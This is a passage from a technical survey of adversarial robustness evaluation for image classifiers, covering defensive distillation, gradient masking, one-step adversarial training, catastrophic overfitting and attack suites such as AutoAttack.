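Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". This fairly describes the MNIST results, where the distances grew by 13% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances grew by about 80%, a relative increase that is harder to dismiss. Still, the average $L_\infty$ change was 0.023, which is within the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031), even though the attack had to reach a random target class.

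Their temperature experiment is more direct evidence that the defence worked by masking gradients. They trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, just as in the original evaluation. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their own $L_2$ attack showed no relationship with temperature (a correlation of −0.05), so raising the temperature had not moved those examples any further away.

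Other attacks avoided the distilled network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another. The attacker asks the distilled network to label a set of images, trains a substitute network on those labels, and runs FGSM on the substitute. The resulting images fooled networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, although FGSM failed when applied to those networks directly. Carlini and Wagner also transferred examples from an ordinary network, and almost all of them fooled the distilled network if the ordinary network misclassified them confidently enough. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also broke defensive distillation, using only the labels that the model outputs.

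By 2017 the developers accepted that attackers could evade the defence. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that it destroyed the gradients that FGSM and JSMA rely on "instead of reducing the model's error". They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for images about which the first network is uncertain. Direct and transfer attacks on the variant produced similar error rates, which they took as a sign that it was less likely than the original to mask gradients.

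### No fixed order of strength

A model that withstands a strong attack can still fail against a weaker one. Defensive distillation stopped the iterative L-BFGS attack and both versions of JSMA, but it did not stop a one-step attack aimed at a chosen class.

The unmodified JSMA fails for a different reason, since it uses logits, whose gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner point out that JSMA gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and raises a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −85. The unlikely class still has a probability of practically zero, so the change would help the attack. JSMA still gives the pixel a score of zero, because the total of the other classes' logits has gone up. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger.

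That explanation is incomplete. If distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, it would also multiply all of JSMA's derivatives by 100. Their signs and the ranking of the pixel pairs would stay the same, so JSMA would choose the same pixels. Training on soft labels must also have changed the logits relative to one another, but Carlini and Wagner report only their overall size.

The success of the targeted one-step attack follows from the two-class calculation. This attack reduces $-\log p_w$, the loss for the wrong class it wants, and the gradient of that loss is

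$$\nabla L_w = p_y\,(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_w).$$

In exact arithmetic, stepping down this gradient changes every pixel in the same direction as ordinary FGSM. The only difference is the factor multiplying that direction, which is $p_w$ for ordinary FGSM and $p_y$ for the targeted attack. With a gap of 500, $p_w$ rounds to 0 and $p_y$ rounds to 1.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested networks distilled at $T = 50$ in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. On two of their three datasets, FGSM run on the distilled networks usually returned the original images because the gradients vanished, so these images didn't fool the other networks either. FGSM images computed on other networks did fool the distilled ones. With targeted FGSM, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the rest.

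Katzir and Elovici (2019) analyze distillation formally in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* and conclude that it is highly effective against untargeted attacks but unsuitable against targeted ones. The claim about untargeted attacks is too broad, because it holds only for attacks that use the softmax loss. If an untargeted attack instead reduces the gap between the logits, its gradient has no factor of $p_w$ that could vanish.

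They also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, because training relies on the same gradients. This is a reasonable objection to hiding gradients but a weaker one to defences in general, since adversarial training can remove some adversarial examples while leaving the gradients usable.

This seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the gradients were zero for the L-BFGS attack, which is also targeted. The discrepancy probably comes from how each program computes the loss. If it first calculates $p_w$, rounds it to zero and then takes the logarithm, there is no usable gradient. If it calculates $\log p_w$ directly from the logits, the result is about −500 and the gradient is normal. Two implementations of the same attack could therefore both look correct but produce opposite results on the same network.

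### The unexplained failure of FGSM

Dividing the logits by $T$ repaired both the L-BFGS attack and JSMA. Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remained effective against FGSM even after the rescaling, and that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon". They cite the 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel for this result, but that report describes no rescaling, so it is unclear how the experiment was run.

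Vanishing gradients cannot be the cause, because dividing the logits by $T$ returns the softmax to its training temperature. At $T = 100$, a gap of 500 between logits becomes 5 again. Carlini and Wagner's version of FGSM was targeted, which may have contributed, since a single step often fails to reach a chosen class even on an ordinary network.

Later experiments suggest that the failure was not general. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) studied a different defence, which trains a network's hidden units to operate where their outputs barely respond to changes in their inputs. They reproduced it in two small networks, one with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at 0 and 1, and one with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for any negative input.

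| Network | Clean accuracy | Under ordinary FGSM | Under FGSM with rescaled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid units | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the sigmoid network, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. Brendel and Bethge computed new gradients on a copy with less steep sigmoids, then tested the resulting images on the original network. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, as it does after distillation, so they scaled down the outputs of the last layer before computing the gradient. This is essentially the same as dividing the logits by $T$. With this change, a single untargeted step fooled the network on nearly every image. Neither they nor Ross and Doshi-Velez repeated the rescaling experiment on a distilled network, so the original observation still has no direct explanation.

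## Models trained on one-step adversarial examples

Defensive distillation stopped FGSM by making the gradient vanish. Adversarial training with a one-step attack can stop it in a way that is harder to notice, because the gradient keeps a normal size but points in a direction that does little damage over the distance the attack moves. The network then scores well on the attack used in its training and badly on stronger ones.

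This can happen because one-step training recomputes the perturbations from the current weights at every update. An update can lower the training loss by making the network better at classifying perturbed images, or by making the attack produce weaker perturbations. Neither the training loss nor a test that uses the same attack shows which of the two happened.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines for about 150,000 updates. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions, which they weighted at 0.3 relative to the clean images.

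The training attack took one signed step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The budget varied at random between images, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained with a single fixed budget became robust only to that value.

They then tested the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using both the one-step attack and an iterative version of it. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice of label is correct.

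| Attack | Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step | Adversarially trained | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative | Adversarially trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Training on one-step adversarial examples lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. At ε = 16, the trained network correctly classified 73.9% of the images under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative attack, so the one-step score overstated robust accuracy by at least 72 points. Under the iterative attack, the trained network did only 0.8 points better than the ordinary one.

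An untargeted iterative attack was much weaker against both networks. At ε = 16, it left the ordinary network with 25.9% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 23.2%, so by this measure adversarial training had made the network slightly less robust.

Kurakin and colleagues stated that one-step training did not protect against iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples did not help either, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They found some indirect protection against transfer attacks, because iterative examples transferred poorly. Among examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled a second copy, but only 13% of the iterative targeted ones did.

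### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, their model classified the perturbed images more accurately than the originals. Accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% under FGSM at ε = 2, and 88.7% at ε = 8.

They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, and its single step is a simple, predictable function of the image and that label. A network trained on many images perturbed this way can learn to recover the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with one-step attacks that do not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

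Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against testing with FGSM or any other one-step method that uses the true label, and recommended using the model's predicted label instead. If the model is wrong about the clean image, the perturbation then no longer reveals the true label. At ε = 8, at least 12.1% of all images went from wrong to right under FGSM, and using the predicted label should prevent most of these changes.

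However, computing the perturbation from the predicted label instead of the true label changes nothing for images the model already classifies correctly, because the two labels are the same and therefore give the same perturbation. Counting every image misclassified before the attack as a failure doesn't affect these images either. Both rules prevent a score above clean accuracy, but neither makes the attack stronger. The 73.9% in the ImageNet table came from an attack that never used the true label.

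Nobody had noticed label leaking on MNIST because it was rare there. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained network from 2014, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training can fail even without label leaking. Such training replaces the worst permitted perturbation in the saddle-point problem with the output of a single step, $\delta_1$:

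$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\ x+\delta_1(\theta,x),\ y)\big].$$

The perturbation depends on the weights $\theta$. A network can therefore reach a low value by being robust, so that no permitted change produces a high loss. It can also reach one by having a loss surface on which the single step ends far from the worst point:

$$L(\theta,\ x+\delta_1,\ y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y).$$

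Tramèr and colleagues call the second kind of solution a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in ways its designers did not intend.

They looked for this in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after one step with the loss after an iterative attack. The one-step loss averaged 19% of the iterative loss for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained network. The two perturbations also pointed in less similar directions, with their average cosine similarity falling from 0.13 to 0.02.

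The gradient was larger on average in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so it had not vanished, unlike the gradient in a distilled network. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature very close to the original image, so the gradient measured there was a poor guide to the loss further away.

Training on one-step examples weakened the attack itself. One-step examples computed on the trained network produced a 31.1% error rate on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had simply learned to recognise one-step perturbations, the ones computed on it should still have worked on other networks.

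Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on smaller datasets. They trained networks of several sizes on FGSM examples, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks overfitted to those examples, did poorly on unmodified images and had no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues still considered FGSM a reasonable training attack at smaller budgets, where it often finds perturbations close to PGD's.

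### Random steps and transfer attacks

If the misleading curvature lies very close to the original image, an attack can move away before it computes the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a random signed step of size $\alpha$, followed by a gradient step with the rest of the budget:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(n), \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x')),$$

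where $n$ is a vector of random normal values. They usually set $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$.

In a hypothetical example, an attack can change a single pixel by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. The margin starts at 2.5 and falls by 0.5 for every level the pixel gets brighter, so the network fails beyond 5 levels. The exception is a small ripple within one level of the original value, where the margin briefly rises with brightness. FGSM measures the slope inside the ripple, so it darkens the pixel by 8 levels and raises the margin from 2.5 to 6.5 instead of lowering it.

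A random step of 4 levels moves the pixel outside the ripple. If that step brightens the pixel, the gradient step adds another 4 levels, the margin reaches −1.5, and the network misclassifies the image. If it darkens the pixel, the gradient step only returns it to its original value. Across thousands of pixels, about half would end at the full budget in the harmful direction, and the rest would return to where they started. If their effects add up, the attack does about half of the possible damage.

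Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/256, again targeting the least likely class. The table gives accuracy under attack, and its last column is for the most successful of four one-step transfer attacks, each using examples from a different network.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
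| Inception v3, ordinary | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 56.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 63.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% | 62.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 69.0% |

For the adversarially trained Inception v3, replacing half of the gradient step with random noise lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. A random step followed by a gradient step also lowered accuracy more than two gradient steps did, so the gradient at the original image was a less effective direction for the first step than a random one.

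The transfer attacks point to the same problem. An attack that uses a network's weights should fool it more often than one that doesn't, and it did on both ordinary networks. But both networks trained on one-step examples were fooled more often by one-step examples made from other networks than by those made from their own weights. This also undermined the hope Kurakin and colleagues had expressed about attackers without access to the weights.

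On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues used the predicted label rather than the true one to generate adversarial examples for training, so label leaking could not explain these results. One small network misclassified 3.7% of FGSM examples generated against itself, 17.1% when the attack began with a random step, and 29.3% of FGSM examples transferred from another network.

An MNIST network trained on the random-step attack had over 90% accuracy under that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

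The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, includes examples computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken those examples. This raised the Inception ResNet v2's accuracy under the worst of a set of transfer attacks from 65.5% to 73.0%, but white-box iterative attacks remained about as effective as before.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Because of these results, many researchers believed for some years that FGSM was too weak for training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that FGSM training often works at first and then fails suddenly, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

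Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, using a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It happened around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training images.

| Measure on the test set | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

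Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\ \nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

A value of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout the permitted region, so FGSM finds the best perturbation, while a value near 0 means the gradient's direction at the original image gives almost no information about its direction elsewhere. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step was an adequate training attack. After the collapse, a tester using only FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled.

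Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 25 to 100 batches to observe the event more closely. Most of the fall in accuracy under attack took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

A weak iterative attack did not reveal the collapse either. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under 10-step PGD was falling. Three such steps can move a pixel value at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the budget of 8/255.

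### Explanations for the collapse

Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM examples are not varied enough. Starting from the original image, FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so the network never trains on the changes in between. As evidence, they found that PGD tended to use more of these intermediate changes when attacking a collapsed network than when attacking a robust one.

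Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by running ordinary PGD training but pushing every finished perturbation to the extreme values. The resulting network had 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. This kind of variety is therefore unnecessary as long as the attack takes enough steps to choose the right extreme values.

They attributed the collapse to a loss of local linearity instead, and reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters that were responsible in deep networks.

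In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) kept the direction of the FGSM step fixed and varied its length. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 still did well at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with a fixed budget on ImageNet, and the model in the one-pixel FGSM example failed in the same way.

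Pan argues that training does not repair the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss. He moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, and recomputed the one-step attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, while the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' account of two very different solutions with similar training losses, and adds that no loss barrier separates them. Pan's mathematical argument for why the weights drift along such paths is informal.

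*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that during the collapse the network almost completely forgets features that are useful for more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the one-step perturbation as something like a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that switches a network to a particular answer, which is close to the explanation of label leaking. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity, and it isn't clear which change comes first.

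### Random starts and gradient alignment

The simplest fix is to start the FGSM step at a random point within the budget. Wong and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, testing each network with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
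| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 minutes |

Unlike the random start in Tramèr and colleagues' attack, this one is drawn uniformly from the whole budget and is followed by a larger gradient step. The benefit is easily lost, as the fourth row shows, because a step of 16/255 always carries the perturbation back to the edge of the budget.

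Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, which suits FGSM's linear approximation, and not because of the randomness itself. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average $L_2$ length is about the same as for plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. When they trained with that smaller step and no randomness, the network had 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with random starts and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. They stopped all three kinds of training early, before a collapse could affect the results.

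If this explanation is right, random starts should fail once the budget gets large enough. In the same study, random starts extended the range of budgets for which FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, at higher budgets.

Early stopping only partly solves this problem. Wong and colleagues ran 5-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. With this method, the network in the first row of the table kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended too soon.

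A more direct remedy is GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed to keep the gradients aligned. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\ \nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With it, FGSM training did not collapse even at a budget of 32/255, or when training continued for 200 epochs. The drawback is speed. The penalty contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate through a gradient, which made it about three times slower than plain FGSM training and used up much of the saving over PGD.

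### Newer remedies

Teymourian and colleagues reduce this computation by comparing two gradients that training already computes, one before the FGSM step and one after it. In one run, their measure began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Their training method, SORA, lowers the maximum step size when the gradients disagree, and draws a random step size for each pixel value up to that maximum.

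They also found that remedies developed on CIFAR-10 do not always work on other datasets. N-FGSM uses larger random starts. On PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of tissue, it had 74.86% clean accuracy but 1.90% under AutoAttack, while SORA had 84.88% and 35.54%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the gap between the two methods under AutoAttack was much smaller, with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 18.56% for SORA.

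Pan's method lets the drift begin, then reverses it by resetting the network to the running average of its weights whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD on a validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. Half of his CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. None of the four runs with resets did, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%.

A reset has to happen before the average deteriorates. On one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the first reset by an epoch, by which time the average had deteriorated too, and the final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Resets also could not rescue plain FGSM training, because its average drifts along with the weights. Pan calculates that seeing no collapses in only four runs would be consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

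### The case for one-step training

Wong and colleagues concluded that a defender needs a strong attack for testing but not necessarily for training. With a random start and standard methods for speeding up training, they reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after about 6 minutes of training. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, they reached 43% after 12 hours.

They expected readers to doubt a network trained on such a weak attack, so they also used formal verification, which can prove that no permitted change to an image alters its label. They trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 but verified them at 0.1, because verification at 0.3 would have taken too long. They proved robustness for 96.8% of images after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Accuracies under the PGD attack were 97.53% and 97.66%, so PGD overstated these networks' robustness by less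 than a percentage point. This is strong evidence that one-step training can produce real robustness, though only for small networks and an easy budget.

Their statement that FGSM training is "as effective as" PGD training was too strong for CIFAR-10, where their table shows PGD training with the same speed-ups doing 4.6 points better. Later methods have closed most of that gap. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods and trained each three times, with the same architecture, schedule and data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, with the standard deviation between runs.

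| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random starts | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Plain FGSM training scores well above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under 10-step PGD, which works like early stopping.

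Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. That holds for plain PGD, but the fast methods also used weight averaging, so PGD with weight averaging (the last row) is the fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, the best fast method falls 0.4 points short of it while taking about 40% as long. The result also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET and 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging.

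A defender who wants training that takes little compute therefore has good options, but still has to test each trained network, because two runs of the same method can differ greatly in robustness. ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, averaged 50.74% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 47.19% under 50-step PGD in the benchmark, which looks competitive. Under AutoAttack it averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. With only three runs, a spread that large suggests that one collapsed to a few per cent while the other two did not. The collapse barely showed under 10-step PGD, where the standard deviation was only 3.46 points.

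## Standard attack suites and checks for weak attacks

The ELLE networks in the last section looked competitive under 10-step PGD and poor under AutoAttack, so the result depended largely on the choice of attack. Testers have tried to reduce the effect of this choice by sharing attack code, running fixed suites of several attacks, and checking for signs that an attack has failed.

### What CleverHans can establish

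CleverHans, the library that Goodfellow and Papernot recommended in 2017, provides standard implementations of attacks. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) explains that a high score may come from a robust model or from a weak version of the attack, and that readers cannot tell which if every laboratory writes its own code. Version 2.1.0 contained eleven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, JSMA and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Users were supposed to report the version number and every attack setting. If a bug fix changed any benchmark result, the developers raised the first digit of the version number to warn people against comparing old and new scores.

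The technical report also says that researchers who use the library "can be assured" that high accuracy "corresponds to a robust model". Goodfellow and Papernot had made the stronger claim in 2017 that high accuracy against a CleverHans attack would show conclusively that a defence is strong.

Even a perfectly implemented attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the inequality from the first section, $\mathrm{Rob}(\varepsilon) \le \mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon)$, holds for every attack $A$. Correct code rules out bugs as a reason why $\mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon)$ might be far too high, but other reasons remain. For example, a correct implementation of FGSM still returns the original image when a distilled network's gradient rounds to zero.

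The CleverHans technical report illustrates how to report a result with a sample sentence about a model that has 97.9% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. This result shows only that the model's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 97.9%. It could be far lower, as it was for one of the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on one-step examples. Low accuracy under a CleverHans attack, however, is conclusive evidence that a model is weak at the budget tested.

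### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a model correctly classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images. Attack A makes it misclassify 1,500 of these and attack B makes it misclassify 2,000, with 1,000 images in both groups. Accuracy is 75% under A and 70% under B. Together the attacks cause errors on 1,500 + 2,000 − 1,000 = 2,500 images, which leaves 6,500 classified correctly, or 65%.

A tester who reported only the lower of the two scores would miss the 500 images that A breaks and B does not. The two scores are not enough to calculate the combined one. With the same totals, it would be 70% if B broke everything that A did, and 55% if no image fell to both. The tester therefore has to keep the result for each image and compute

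$$\mathrm{Acc}_{A,B}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ f(B(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

The share of images classified correctly under both attacks is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as both attacks keep to the same norm and budget. Adding another attack can lower the bound or leave it unchanged, so a useless attack only wastes computation.

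Attacks in a suite normally run one after another, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, demonstrate this on 50 CIFAR-10 images with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The model classified 46 of the images correctly. The first attack broke 19 of them, and the second broke one of the remaining 27, which left an accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58%. (On the full test set the same model has 59.53% accuracy under all four attacks. With only 50 images the standard error is about 7 points, so the lower figure is nothing to worry about.)

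Combining attacks helps more on some models than on others. *Mind the box* (2021) adapts AutoAttack to the $L_1$ norm and reports each component's results. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 34.5%, 34.7%, 42.4% and 56.8% under the four attacks separately, and 31.0% under the combination. On another, the best single attack came within 0.1 points of the combination.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack fixes both the choice of attacks and their settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after noticing that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines produced poor evaluations. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune attacks afresh for each defence.

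Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which adjusts its own step size. For an $L_\infty$ budget, let $z_{k+1}$ be the point that an ordinary signed PGD step would reach from $x_k$, and let $P$ be the projection back into the permitted set. APGD then moves to

$$x_{k+1} = P\big[x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big],$$

so it carries over part of its previous move. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review increased the loss. It also does so if it left the step size alone at the last review and has found no higher loss since. After each halving, it restarts from the best image found so far. The early steps therefore explore the permitted set, and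 the later ones search around the most promising point.

In the one-pixel example from earlier sections, PGD with a step of 0.8 alternated forever between two correctly classified points. APGD's first step takes the pixel from 0 to 1, where FGSM stopped. The gradient there points back towards 0, but APGD also carries over a quarter of its first move, so it lands on 0.5, where the margin is lowest. It hits the exact minimum by luck here, but in general APGD escapes such cycles through its rule for halving the step size.

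The two versions of APGD maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin. Dividing by another difference of logits makes the loss independent of their scale. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, the same number. A network that inflates its logits, as a distilled one does, therefore cannot make this loss saturate.

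AutoAttack runs a targeted form of the DLR loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The targeted form needs a different denominator. With the original one, if the correct class had the highest logit and the target class had the third-highest, the loss would equal −1 everywhere nearby and have no useful gradient.

Croce and Hein measured the effects of the step size and the loss separately on 43 models trained for $L_\infty$ robustness. Under ordinary PGD with momentum, using the step size that most often worked best, the models averaged 54.84% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the untargeted DLR loss. Under APGD, which sets its step size automatically, they averaged 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by 1 to 2.

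The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves towards it while keeping close to the original image. AutoAttack counts a success if the change is within the budget. FAB also runs against nine target classes, because considering every class at once would require a Jacobian matrix too large for datasets such as ImageNet.

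Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients, so useless gradients can't mislead it. This makes it the suite's main protection against gradient masking. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these models, 49 always gave the same output for the same image. AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, its measured accuracy was 0.03 points higher than in the original paper, which had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, requiring much more computation than AutoAttack.

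The table shows why the suite needs different kinds of attacks. It lists the CIFAR-10 accuracy of four published defences, including the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, under perturbations limited to about 8/255.

| Model | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
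| Defence 1 | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Defence 2 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Defence 3 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the first network, the attacks perform about equally well, except for Square Attack, which is the weakest. On Defence 2, however, Square Attack does best and FAB fails on every image. On Defence 3, APGD with the cross-entropy loss leaves 89.48% of the images correctly classified, although every one of them has an adversarial example. Across all the models, APGD with the DLR loss is the most reliable component, never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack. The others fall short of the best by up to 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

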